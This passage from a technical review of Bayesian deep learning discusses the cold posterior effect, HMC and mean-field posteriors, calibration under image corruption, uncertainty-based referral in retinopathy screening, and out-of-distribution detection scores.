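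Laurence Aitchison suggested in 2020 that the effect comes from how people build datasets. Suppose they keep an image only if S labellers independently agree on its class. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, three labellers will all choose "cat" with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The correct likelihood is then the network's probability raised to the power S, which amounts to multiplying the KL term by 1/S.

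Noci and colleagues tested this by training a network to imitate the labellers and keeping only images on which labels drawn at random from the network agreed. Cooling helped when they filtered both the training and test images, but not when they filtered only the training images. Filtering removes ambiguous test images, so more confident predictions score better. Curation can therefore produce the effect, but it did not do so on the real CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. People had curated both datasets, yet T = 1 was close to optimal without augmentation.

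### Poor priors and underfitting

The usual prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution, which can imply strange predictions. When Wenzel and colleagues drew weights for ResNet-20 from N(0, 1), each network gave high probability to the same few classes for almost every image. Changing the width of the Gaussian did not remove the cold posterior effect.

The log-posterior includes the log-prior once, while every training example adds a log-likelihood term. A poor prior should therefore do more damage when there are fewer examples. Noci and colleagues trained on random subsets of SVHN, from 4,096 to 32,768 images, without augmentation. Cooling helped most on the smallest subsets, even though it had not helped on the full dataset. Random sampling does not change how people labelled the images, so curation cannot explain this result.

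They found a similar pattern in an artificial problem with two clusters of points, where a straight line is the best boundary between the classes. With 32 training points, the ordinary posterior of a small network gave a more complicated boundary than the cold posterior. This suggests that the Gaussian prior gives too much weight to complicated functions.

Results on full datasets are more favourable to Gaussian priors. In the HMC experiments of Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, Bayesian neural networks did better than an ordinary network at every prior width tested. For approximate methods, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect* (2026) compared Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, which differ in how much probability they give to large weights. The choice made little difference to Bayes by Backprop or the other methods tested. The study used fixed settings for each prior,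 so it does not rule out gains from tuning the width or allowing correlated weights.

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to a cold posterior effect only if the posterior underfits. This is compatible with the results on augmentation and small datasets, because in both cases the data may have too little influence relative to the prior.

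The same work shows that a cold posterior is also the ordinary posterior for a different prior and likelihood. In the one-weight model, the posterior at T = 0.1 is the ordinary posterior for a noise variance of 0.1 and a prior variance of 0.1. Classification takes an extra step, because class probabilities no longer sum to one after cooling. For example, T = 0.5 squares the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), giving (0.81, 0.01), which sum to 0.82. Dividing by 0.82 gives a proper likelihood of (0.988, 0.012), and the factor of 0.82 becomes part of the prior. For the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), the factor is only 0.5, so the new prior gives higher probability to weights that make confident predictions on the training inputs. Wenzel and colleagues had rejected an earlier claim that changing the likelihood alone was enough.

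### One temperature for familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Cooling can also help when the prior and likelihood are correct, because it offsets errors in the mean-field approximation. Odgers and colleagues show that, in their linear models, cooling leaves the mean of the mean-field posterior unchanged and multiplies every variance by T. In the earlier regression with two weights and two inputs that were always equal, the mean-field variance was too large in the direction of the data and too small in the perpendicular direction. The table gives the ratio of the mean-field variance at each temperature T to the exact variance at T = 1.

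| Temperature | Along the data | Across the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.020 |
| 0.505 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 51 | 101 | 1 |

A temperature of 0.505 makes the predictions correct along the data but leaves their variance across the data 101 times too small. Raising the temperature to 51 corrects the predictions across the data but makes their variance along the data 101 times too large. With 1,024 weights, the best temperatures are 0.011 along the data and 1.10 across the data.

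Odgers and colleagues found the same conflict in real regression data. For familiar test points, the mean-field predictions were closest to the exact ones at a temperature below 1, by every measure of distance tested. For unfamiliar points, the best match always came at a higher temperature, often above 1.

So no single temperature can suit both kinds of input. People tend to choose T by testing on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. If mean-field errors cause the cold posterior effect, this procedure selects a low temperature, which makes the network more certain about unfamiliar inputs, where it was already too certain.

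Some evidence suggests that mean-field errors matter in deep networks too. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect* varied T from 1 down to 0.0000001 on three image datasets, without augmentation. Cooling clearly improved Bayes by Backprop and IVON, both mean-field methods, but made less difference to methods that train several networks and push them apart. Accurate samplers also needed no cooling on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, so the mean-field approximation is a plausible cause of the cold posterior effect in Bayes by Backprop. Even at their best temperatures, the two mean-field methods performed worst in the comparison, although the researchers had a small tuning budget and selected settings by accuracy.

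*Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower posterior temperatures went with higher scores on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games used to test reinforcement learning. The opposite might be expected, because exploring unfamiliar situations requires uncertainty, and a warmer posterior provides more of it. The scores depend on both prediction quality and exploration, so it is unclear from them which of the two improved.

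### Sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on 512 of Google's TPU chips to get as close as possible to the exact posterior. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle and simulates its motion over a surface defined by the posterior. It then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for errors in the simulation. Their sampler used the whole training set to calculate every gradient, unlike the one used by Wenzel and colleagues.

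Each sample for CIFAR-10 took 70,248 gradient calculations and about an hour. The researchers ran three chains from different random starts, discarded the first 50 samples from each, and kept 240. The total computation exceeded 60 million passes through the training data, enough to train about 120,000 ordinary networks for 500 passes each.

The experiment used a 20-layer network at T = 1, without augmentation. The table compares one HMC chain with a single ordinary network, an ensemble of 50 such networks, and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that uses minibatches and needs less computation. The scores for corrupted images are averages over all of CIFAR-10-C, which applies noise, blur and other changes at five intensities. Agreement is the percentage of images for which a method chose the same class as HMC. HMC's own agreement score compares one chain with the other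 two combined.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, clean | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 78.0% |

HMC was the most accurate of these methods on clean images, which contradicts the claim that the ordinary posterior predicts poorly. However, the ordinary network was trained without data augmentation, which put it at a disadvantage. With augmentation, the ordinary ResNet-20 of Wenzel and colleagues reached 92.2% accuracy, higher than HMC's accuracy here, although the two networks and training sets differed slightly.

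On corrupted images, HMC did no better than an ordinary network and much worse than an ensemble. A mean-field network also beat HMC on these images, with 75.4% accuracy, even though it agreed with HMC on clean images less often than the ensemble did. Good accuracy on corrupted images is therefore no evidence that a method approximates the posterior well. Seligmann and colleagues later compared newer methods with the same HMC samples and found that those that describe the region around one peak of the posterior approximated it better than deep ensembles did.

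The calibration results were less clear. On clean images, HMC tended to be underconfident, and the deep ensemble and the mean-field network were better calibrated. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that HMC had poor accuracy and NLL on most types of image corruption, but mixed ECE.

HMC did fairly well at detecting images from outside the CIFAR-10 classes. With confidence as the score, its AUROC was 0.857 for CIFAR-100 and 0.881 for SVHN, compared with 0.853 on both for the ensemble. A specialised detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's features for an image lie from those of the training classes, reached 0.882 and 0.991.

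These samples may not represent the exact posterior. If the chains had fully explored it, each would give nearly the same predictions. But one chain and the other two combined chose different classes for 6% of clean images and 14% of corrupted ones. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues also compared the variation within chains with the variation across them. The two were close for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but some individual weights differed greatly between chains. HMC therefore has errors of its own as a reference, and the chains disagree most on the corrupted images, where HMC's accuracy was most surprising.

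### Weights that the training data leave free

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the poor accuracy on corrupted images to a property of the exact posterior, which imperfect sampling would not explain away. "Covariate shift" means that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Handwritten digits from MNIST provide the simplest example, because some pixels near the border are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The failure happens in four steps:

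1. During training, the network multiplies each weight on such a pixel by zero, so the weight has no effect on the likelihood.
2. If the prior treats the weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior. Every posterior sample then contains a random value for it.
3. A corruption such as fog or added noise gives the border pixels values other than zero.
4. The network multiplies these values by the random weights and passes the result to the next layer.

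If 100 border pixels change from 0 to 0.5 and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the change adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.5 to a hidden unit's pre-activation. A MAP network avoids this noise because weight decay pushes the unused weights to zero.

This noise would cancel out in the average prediction of a linear model, but it does not in a ReLU network. If a unit's pre-activation would be 0 without the noise, and the noise is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, the ReLU outputs either 0.5 or 0. Its average output is therefore 0.25, while the MAP network's output is 0.

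The same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant in the training data. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, like the inputs in the two-weight regression, the difference between their weights keeps its prior spread and adds noise to predictions on images where they differ. In convolutional networks, the problem arises when such a relation holds within the small image patches that the first layer processes.

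Experiments on MNIST support this explanation. The first-layer weights sampled by HMC had almost exactly their prior spread along directions in which the training images barely vary, while the MAP weights were close to zero along those directions. Adding noise to the test images along the 50 directions with the least variation reduced HMC's accuracy but hardly affected the MAP network. The two performed about equally well when the noise was added along the 50 directions with the most variation.

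HMC sometimes failed badly on corrupted images. With a Laplace prior, a convolutional network sampled by HMC did no better than guessing on digits with fog or increased brightness, while a ten-member ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. HMC did best on digits that were rotated, shifted, scaled or sheared, changes that largely preserve the relations between pixels. On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest pixelation, ResNet-20 reached 44% accuracy with HMC and 69% with MAP weights.

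Mean-field inference only partly prevents this problem. In the regression with two equal inputs, it wrongly shrinks the variance perpendicular to the data from 1 to 1/51, which reduces the noise in predictions when the inputs differ. But the best mean-field posterior still gives the weight on an always-black pixel its prior distribution. If a network starts with small standard deviations, training may stop before they widen to match the prior.

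### Priors that narrow the unused weights

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed a prior, EmpCov, that gives the first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs do not vary:

p(w₁) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here w₁ contains the first-layer weights leading to one hidden unit, Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. The prior uses the training images but not their labels. If a pixel is always black, its weight has a prior variance of ε. With ε = 0.0001, the weight's standard deviation is 0.01 instead of 0.1, so the noise in the example above falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

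The new prior improved accuracy on most types of corruption for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Both became competitive with deep ensembles, and the gains were largest for added noise and for images from a different dataset with the same kinds of objects. The prior helped much less with a convolutional network on MNIST, so the researchers designed a second one for that case. It also limits the sum of the weights, and it improved accuracy substantially.

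Simpler changes did not solve the problem. Networks with Laplace or Student-t priors were still vulnerable. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise, but on MNIST it lowered accuracy on brightened and striped digits and gave no significant improvement on average.

EmpCov did not remove the weakness entirely. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, HMC with this prior was still less accurate than a MAP network. The prior also covers only the first layer. If a hidden unit outputs zero for every training image, the data don't constrain its outgoing weights, just as they don't constrain the weights on a pixel that is always black. Those outgoing weights then add noise when a new image activates the unit.

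## Calibration on corrupted images

Two studies measured the calibration of Bayes by Backprop on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and their results conflict. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that its calibration error was half that of a deterministic network. In 2023, Seligmann and colleagues found that its error was slightly larger than a deterministic network's. Both studies used a 20-layer residual network, and their deterministic networks had almost the same error at medium levels of corruption, so the conflict probably comes from how each group built and trained its Bayesian network.

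### Rotated and translated digits

Ovadia and colleagues first tested LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. They gave the weights in every layer a distribution, used Flipout to reduce gradient noise and averaged each prediction over 300 weight samples. They compared this network with deterministic networks with and without temperature scaling, networks with Monte Carlo dropout, and ensembles of ten networks. They then rotated the test digits by increasing angles, or slid them sideways so that pixels leaving one edge reappeared at the other.

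The variational network was the least accurate on the ordinary test digits. On strongly rotated or translated digits, all the methods lost accuracy at a similar rate, but the variational network had by far the best Brier score. Its confidence was generally the lowest, which helps when accuracy falls. If accuracy drops to 60%, for example, a network with an average confidence of 90% is overconfident by 30 percentage points, while one with an average of 70% is overconfident by only 10. The trends were similar for a fully connected network with two hidden layers.

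Lower confidence helps any overconfident network under strong shift, even if its weight posterior is inaccurate. The variational network's high-confidence predictions were also more accurate than those of the other networks, but lower confidence could partly explain this, because fewer images, and easier ones, then reach any given confidence threshold. The MNIST result is therefore good evidence that the network's lower confidence was useful, but weak evidence that it approximated the posterior well.

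Temperature scaling calibrated the deterministic network well on ordinary digits but not on shifted ones. On shifted digits, nearly every method except the uncorrected deterministic network had a better Brier score than the temperature-scaled network.

### Corrupted photographs in 2019

For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five intensities each, producing 80 corrupted versions of the test set. They scored each method on every version and reported the quartiles. The Brier scores in the table add up the squared differences over the ten classes instead of averaging them, so they can be as high as 2.

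| Method | ECE, 25th percentile | ECE, median | ECE, 75th percentile | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 |

Bayes by Backprop had about half the deterministic network's median ECE. However, temperature scaling and dropout both had lower ECE than Bayes by Backprop at all three quartiles, and temperature scaling only requires fitting one number after ordinary training. The ensemble also did much better than Bayes by Backprop on the harder corruptions.

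Bayes by Backprop did better on the Brier score. Its median was 0.363, against 0.392 for temperature scaling, and the gap widened at the 75th percentile, to 0.604 against 0.670. Its ECE was no better, so the advantage probably came from higher accuracy or better separation between right and wrong answers. At the 25th percentile, its Brier score was slightly worse than the deterministic network's (0.250 against 0.243), so this score improved only on the more damaging corruptions.

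The CIFAR-10 network was only partly Bayesian, and Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get the full method working on ImageNet. Their ImageNet results use a 50-layer residual network and include the method only with distributions over the last layer's weights. This version had a median ECE of 0.106 on corrupted images, compared with 0.102 for the deterministic network and 0.032 for the ensemble.

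The full method also failed on Criteo, a dataset of 37 million online adverts labelled by whether the viewer clicked. The method's ECE was 0.254 at all three quartiles, so corrupting the inputs made almost no difference to its predictions. About a quarter of the adverts led to a click, so a network that always predicted "no click" with near certainty would have almost exactly this ECE, and also the reported Brier score of 0.512. Training probably produced a network that ignored its inputs.

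### The 2023 results

Seligmann and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on clean images and at corruption levels 1, 3 and 5, where 5 is the strongest. They also scored Izmailov and colleagues' HMC samples. The table compares those samples with Bayes by Backprop (BBB), a deterministic network and a deep ensemble.

| Corruption level | Accuracy, deterministic | Accuracy, BBB | ECE, deterministic | ECE, BBB | ECE, ensemble | ECE, HMC |
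|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.925 | 0.898 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.872 | 0.839 | 0.080 | 0.083 | 0.014 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 0.805 | 0.735 | 0.128 | 0.154 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.689 | 0.584 | 0.217 | 0.268 | 0.075 | 0.055 |

On clean and mildly corrupted images, the two single networks had nearly the same ECE. As corruption increased, Bayes by Backprop became clearly worse than the deterministic network, with an NLL of 2.413 against 1.494 at level 5.

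Bayes by Backprop had the higher calibration error because its accuracy was lower, not because its confidence was higher. Both networks were overconfident throughout, so adding the ECE to the accuracy gives the average confidence. At level 5 this is 0.852 for Bayes by Backprop and 0.906 for the deterministic network. Model averaging was associated with confidence about 5 percentage points lower and accuracy more than 10 points lower.

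HMC's accuracy at level 5 was similarly low, at 0.592, but its average confidence was only 0.646. Calibration error can therefore stay small when accuracy is poor, if confidence falls far enough. From clean images to level 5, confidence fell by 19 percentage points for HMC but only 9 for Bayes by Backprop. This suggests that the variational approximation missed much of the disagreement between plausible sets of weights on corrupted images. The comparison is not exact, because Izmailov and colleagues trained without data augmentation and sampled the ordinary posterior, while Seligmann and colleagues multiplied the KL term by 0.2.

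Independent Gaussian weights do not always produce such a large calibration error. IVON, which makes the same mean-field assumption but uses a different optimiser, had an accuracy of 0.617 and an ECE of 0.086 at level 5. However, its accuracy on clean images was comparatively low, at 0.842.

### Why the two studies disagree

The way each study combined the corruption levels cannot explain the conflict. The median over Ovadia and colleagues' 80 versions should roughly correspond to level 3, the middle intensity, in the 2023 study. The deterministic networks had an ECE of 0.127 in the first study and 0.128 in the second, and the ensembles had 0.037 and 0.027. Only Bayes by Backprop differed greatly, at 0.064 and 0.154. Its ECE in the 2023 study was also at least as high as the deterministic network's at every level, so no average over those levels could make it half the deterministic network's.

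The number of weight samples is also an unlikely cause, because both studies averaged over far more than the five or so samples that give most of the benefit. The remaining differences are in the networks and their training.

| Feature of the Bayesian network | 2019 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with distributions | One in each residual branch | All, including normalisation parameters |
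| Prior | Gaussian, with widths learned from the data | Gaussian, with a fixed standard deviation of 1 |
| Factor on the KL term | None mentioned | 0.2 |
| Normalisation | None | Filter response normalisation |
| Activation function | SELU | Swish |
| Starting values | Chosen by automated search | No search described |
| Optimiser | Adam, 200 passes through the data | SGD with momentum, 300 passes |

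No study has varied these features one at a time, so the explanations below are inferences.

The choice of layers could explain much of the difference in accuracy. ResNet-20 has nine residual branches with two convolutional layers each, so about half the layers in the 2019 network had fixed weights and added no noise. Every layer in the 2023 network added noise, including the normalisation layers. A normalisation parameter can rescale a whole channel of activations. If its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.1, one draw might raise every activation in that channel by 10%, and this error does not average out across the image as independent errors would.

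The prior could also have reduced accuracy. A common rule for initializing weights sets their standard deviation to √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to a unit. In ResNet-20's early layers, n is 144, which gives 0.12. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 is about eight times wider, so it encourages far more noise in the weights than these layers could normally have without losing accuracy.

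A rough calculation shows how strong this pressure is. Under the unit Gaussian prior, a weight with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 adds 1.8 nats to the KL term. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so keeping all of them this precise would add about 490,000 nats. A network that assigned equal probability to all ten classes would have a negative log-likelihood of only 50,000 × ln 10 ≈ 115,000 nats over the training set. With the KL term at full strength, the objective would therefore be lower for uniform guessing than for a perfect fit that needed every weight to be this precise. Multiplying the KL term by 0.2 reduces the penalty to about 98,000 nats, so the perfect fit would then have the lower objective. If the prior's width is learned and settles at 0.1, these weights add nothing to the KL term.

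The factor of 0.2 has the drawback of also narrowing the posterior. The sampled networks then make more similar predictions, so averaging them lowers confidence less. Combining a fixed wide prior with a reduced KL term could therefore produce the pattern from 2023, where noisy weights reduced accuracy but predictions on corrupted images were still too similar across samples. The learned prior in the 2019 network may have avoided part of this conflict.

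The studies also tuned their networks differently. Ovadia and colleagues tuned their CIFAR-10 networks for log-likelihood on held-out images, a score that penalises confident mistakes. Seligmann and colleagues used the same learning rate and schedule for almost every method. Their results may be closer to what a user would get without an extensive search for good settings, and the 2019 results of Ovadia and colleagues closer to what careful tuning can achieve.

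The loss of accuracy from making every layer variational seems the most important of these explanations, because the 2023 network was less confident than the deterministic one but still had a larger calibration error. This could be tested directly by training the same network with each prior, first with distributions over the weights in half the layers and then in all of them.

Mean-field networks also came last in the 2026 comparison in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect*. Newer classifiers tend to be less overconfident than these residual networks, so lowering their confidence helps less.

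### Referring uncertain retinal images

Artificial corruptions are convenient because researchers can control their strength, but real images change in less regular ways. Detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a more realistic test because hospitals use different cameras and treat different groups of patients, and a missed case can lead to blindness.

*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) tests networks trained to decide whether a photograph shows disease serious enough to threaten sight. Each network ranks the images by the entropy of its predictions and refers the most uncertain ones to a doctor. The researchers then measure the network's accuracy on the rest.

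Suppose a network makes 150 mistakes on 1,000 images, an accuracy of 85%. If it refers a random half of them for review, about 75 mistakes remain among the other 500, and accuracy is still about 85%. If it instead refers the half it is more uncertain about, and that half contains 100 of the mistakes, only 50 remain and accuracy rises to 90%. The gain depends on ranking mistakes as more uncertain than correct answers, not on the exact probabilities.

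Temperature scaling can't improve this ranking for a deterministic network with two classes, because dividing all the logits by the same number changes the entropy of each prediction but keeps the images in the same order. Averaging over weight samples can change the order, because it lowers confidence most where the samples disagree. Referral therefore tests for a benefit of Bayesian networks that temperature scaling can't provide.

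Filos and colleagues took 35,126 photographs from EyePACS, a collection from the United States, held out a fifth for validation and trained on the rest. They tested on other EyePACS images and on APTOS, a collection from India with different patients and equipment. Their networks were variants of VGG, a plain convolutional design, with about 2.5 million parameters. The mean-field network stored two numbers per weight, so they gave it fewer channels to keep the parameter count the same. The table gives accuracy in percent.

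| Method | US images, no referral | US images, half referred | Indian images, no referral | Indian images, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 84.2 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| Mean-field | 84.3 | 88.1 | 77.2 | 81.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 84.3 |

Without referral, the deterministic and mean-field networks were about equally accurate on each set of images, so the gains from referral mainly reflect the quality of their uncertainty. On the Indian images, referral raised the deterministic network's accuracy by only one percentage point, to 77.5%. Random referral gave 76.9%, so the network's uncertainty was almost useless for choosing which of these images to refer. The mean-field network gained nearly four points. On the US images, its advantage over the deterministic network was smaller: two points, with standard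 errors of about one point. Dropout and ensembles did better than the mean-field network on both sets.

### A larger retinopathy network and two kinds of shift

Band, Rudner and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) with ResNet-50, which has about ten times as many parameters. They tried at least 32 settings for each method, then trained each method with its best setting from six random starts.

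They changed the variational objective to make training more stable. They set the prior's mean equal to each weight's current mean, so the KL term affected only the standard deviation. This removes the penalty for moving the means to fit the data, but the prior is no longer chosen before training. They also scaled down the KL term and varied its scale in cycles during training. They used one weight sample per update because, with limited memory, more samples would have required much smaller batches.

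The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for separating sight-threatening disease from milder or no disease. The last column gives the ECE on the Indian images without referral. The ensemble had three members, and each Bayesian or dropout network averaged five samples.

| Method | US, no referral | India, no referral | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred | ECE, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
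| Deterministic | 87.4 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 | 0.13 |
| Mean-field | 83.3 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 0.13 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 0.09 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 | 0.08 |

On the US images, the mean-field network was the worst of the four. On the Indian images, it was again slightly behind without referral, but much better once it could refer uncertain cases. With 70% of cases referred, the AUROC on the images each network was most certain about was 93.0 for the mean-field network and 55.4, close to guessing, for the deterministic network.

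After a network refers 70% of the 2,929 Indian images, about 879 remain. The deterministic network was 85.4% accurate on the images it kept, which means about 128 wrong diagnoses. The mean-field network was 92.7% accurate on those it kept, which means about 64. Referral lowered the deterministic network's accuracy from 86.2% on all the images to 85.4%.

ECE did not reflect this advantage, since both networks scored 0.13. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by similar amounts on average, but the mean-field network was better at ranking its mistakes as more uncertain than its correct predictions. AUROC without referral was also misleading. All four methods scored higher on the Indian images than on the US ones, so a hospital that checked only this number could conclude that the networks were safe in the new setting.

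Band and colleagues also trained networks on images of eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe and very advanced cases. Every test image showed sight-threatening disease, so every mistake was a missed diagnosis.

Here the mean-field network had a lower ECE than the deterministic one (0.19 against 0.23), but its uncertainty appeared less useful for referral. When each network referred half the images, the mean-field network's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 86.7% and the deterministic network's rose from 74.4% to 93.2%. The standard errors after referral were three to four points, so the order of these two is uncertain. Dropout was clearly better than both, with accuracy rising from 86.4% to 99.5%. Band and colleagues found that the mean-field network had low uncertainty on many of the severe cases it missed, so referral would not have brought those patients to a doctor.

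A change of country and a change in severity therefore gave different rankings, even with the same type of network and the same training method. The results also depended on tuning. The figures above come from networks tuned on US images alone. When Band and colleagues included some shifted images in the validation data, without training on them, both accuracy and referral on the Indian images improved considerably. Since tuning can greatly affect reliability under shift, it is more plausible that differences in tuning explain part of the conflict over CIFAR-10.

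Mean-field networks for medical images still need extra calibration. In *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) argue that maximising the ELBO does not ensure low uncertainty for correct answers and high uncertainty for mistakes. They note that uncertainty estimates often get worse when data are scarce or one class is rare, both common in medicine. They added a term to the training loss that penalises confident mistakes and uncertain correct answers, then adjusted the trained network's predictions with two temperatures. Calibration improved for chest X-rays, retinal photographs and images of skin lesions. These changes directly target the relation between uncertainty and correctness, so the improvement does not imply a closer approximation to the weight posterior.

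## Detecting inputs from outside the training classes

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input and rejects those whose scores fall beyond a threshold. Researchers test it on familiar images mixed with images from another dataset. They usually report AUROC, and often the false-positive rate, the share of familiar images that the detector rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

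### What each score responds to

A network trained with Bayes by Backprop gives a different prediction for each weight sample, and there are several ways to combine these into one score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. One is predictive entropy, the entropy of the averaged prediction. It is also high for ambiguous images, which is a problem if the training data contain many of them. *Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) gives the example of DirtyMNIST, where half the images are computer-generated digits that could be read as more than one number. An ordinary network's entropy separates this dataset poorly from pictures of clothing, because many of the digits have high entropy too.

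In most tests, mutual information detects outside inputs slightly less well than predictive entropy, even though it responds only to disagreement between the samples and so should suit the task better. Raina trained Bayes by Backprop networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested each on four outside datasets. The average AUROC for MNIST was 0.961 with mutual information and 0.980 with predictive entropy. For CIFAR-10, it was 0.930 with mutual information and 0.941 with predictive entropy.

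One possible reason is that the softmax function hides differences between logits. If two weight samples give logits of (10, 0) and (20, 0), both assign the first class a probability above 0.9999, so mutual information is almost zero even though one logit is twice the other. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of (14, 4) and (10, 0) give the same confidence. The probabilities therefore don't show the size of the largest logit, which is often low for unfamiliar images.

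With a weight posterior, the detector can average each class's logit over the samples and take the largest average. Samples of (10, 0) and (0, 10) average to (5, 5), so this score falls when the samples favour different classes. It misses disagreement about the size of a logit, because (15, 0) and (5, 0) average to (10, 0), the same as two identical samples of (10, 0). Raina proposed a score for this case:

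D = 1 / Σ_s η_s², where η_s = z_s / Σ_t z_t

Here z_s is the predicted class's logit in sample s. Two logits of 10 give D = 2, while logits of 15 and 5 give D = 1.6. A lower D indicates an unfamiliar image. D and predictive entropy had about the same average AUROC. But with thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar CIFAR-10 images, D missed 30% of the unfamiliar ones and entropy missed 37%. For CIFAR-10, Raina multiplied the last layer's standard deviations by 100 after training to create more disagreement between samples, so these results are not for the posterior that training produced.

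### The same scores with and without a posterior

Early results depended on the dataset. Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained on MNIST with images from NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many fonts. Most methods produced confident wrong predictions, while the variational network's predictions had higher entropy. When they tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers from SVHN, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy, and last-layer versions of Bayes by Backprop did worse than a deterministic network. High entropy on unfamiliar images is not enough to detect them, because temperature scaling can raise entropy on familiar images too.

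Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, made a more controlled comparison by calculating the same scores for deterministic and Bayesian networks. For MNIST, they trained LeNet-5 on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 digits. The Bayesian version used Bayes by Backprop with a mixture prior and a KL term multiplied by 0.1. For CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18 on 5,000 images. Both versions started from weights trained on ImageNet, which also supplied the Bayesian version's Gaussian prior. All the Bayesian scores used 500 weight samples.

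They also tested two distance scores. The first is the distance from an image's logits to those of its k-th nearest training image. The second, a class-aware score, adds the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the average distance to the other classes. For example, a familiar digit might be 2 units from both its k-th nearest training image and the nearest class, and 10 on average from the other classes, scoring 2 + 2 − 10 = −6. For a strange image, those distances might be 5, 5 and 7, scoring 5 + 5 − 7 = 3.

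The table gives the average AUROC over four outside datasets, for networks trained on 5,000 images. For the MNIST networks, these datasets contained images of clothing, Japanese characters, characters from 50 alphabets, and the letters in NotMNIST. For the CIFAR-10 networks, they were SVHN, CIFAR-100, one dataset of scenes and one of textures.

| Score | MNIST, deterministic | MNIST, Bayesian | CIFAR-10, deterministic | CIFAR-10, Bayesian |
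|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.912 |
| Mutual information | – | 0.953 | – | 0.687 |
| Largest logit | 0.761 | 0.964 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| Distance to neighbours | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| Class-aware distance | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.903 | 0.909 |

Among the Bayesian scores, the largest averaged logit beat entropy and mutual information on both datasets. The plain distance score did not beat entropy on either dataset, so using logits does not always help.

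On MNIST, switching from the deterministic network scored by entropy to the Bayesian network with its best score raises AUROC by 0.17. Changing only the score raises it by about 0.15, and changing only the network raises it by about 0.16, so the two changes mostly correct the same weakness. When each network uses its best score, the Bayesian network's AUROC is higher by 0.024 on MNIST and 0.019 on CIFAR-10. Raina and Schmah report the variation between outside datasets but not between repeated training runs, so differences of this size could partly be due to chance.

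The Bayesian network's advantage was larger with less training data, but the deterministic network was a weak baseline in that setting. Trained on 500 digits, the deterministic network classified 84.2% of test digits correctly, against 92.6% for the Bayesian network. The deterministic network's largest logit had an AUROC of only 0.056 on the characters from 50 alphabets, meaning it was almost always higher for those characters than for digits. Raina and Schmah trained this network by maximum likelihood, without the regularising effect of a prior. Weight decay might have closed some of the gap, so this experiment cannot separate the benefit of averaging over weights from that of regularisation.

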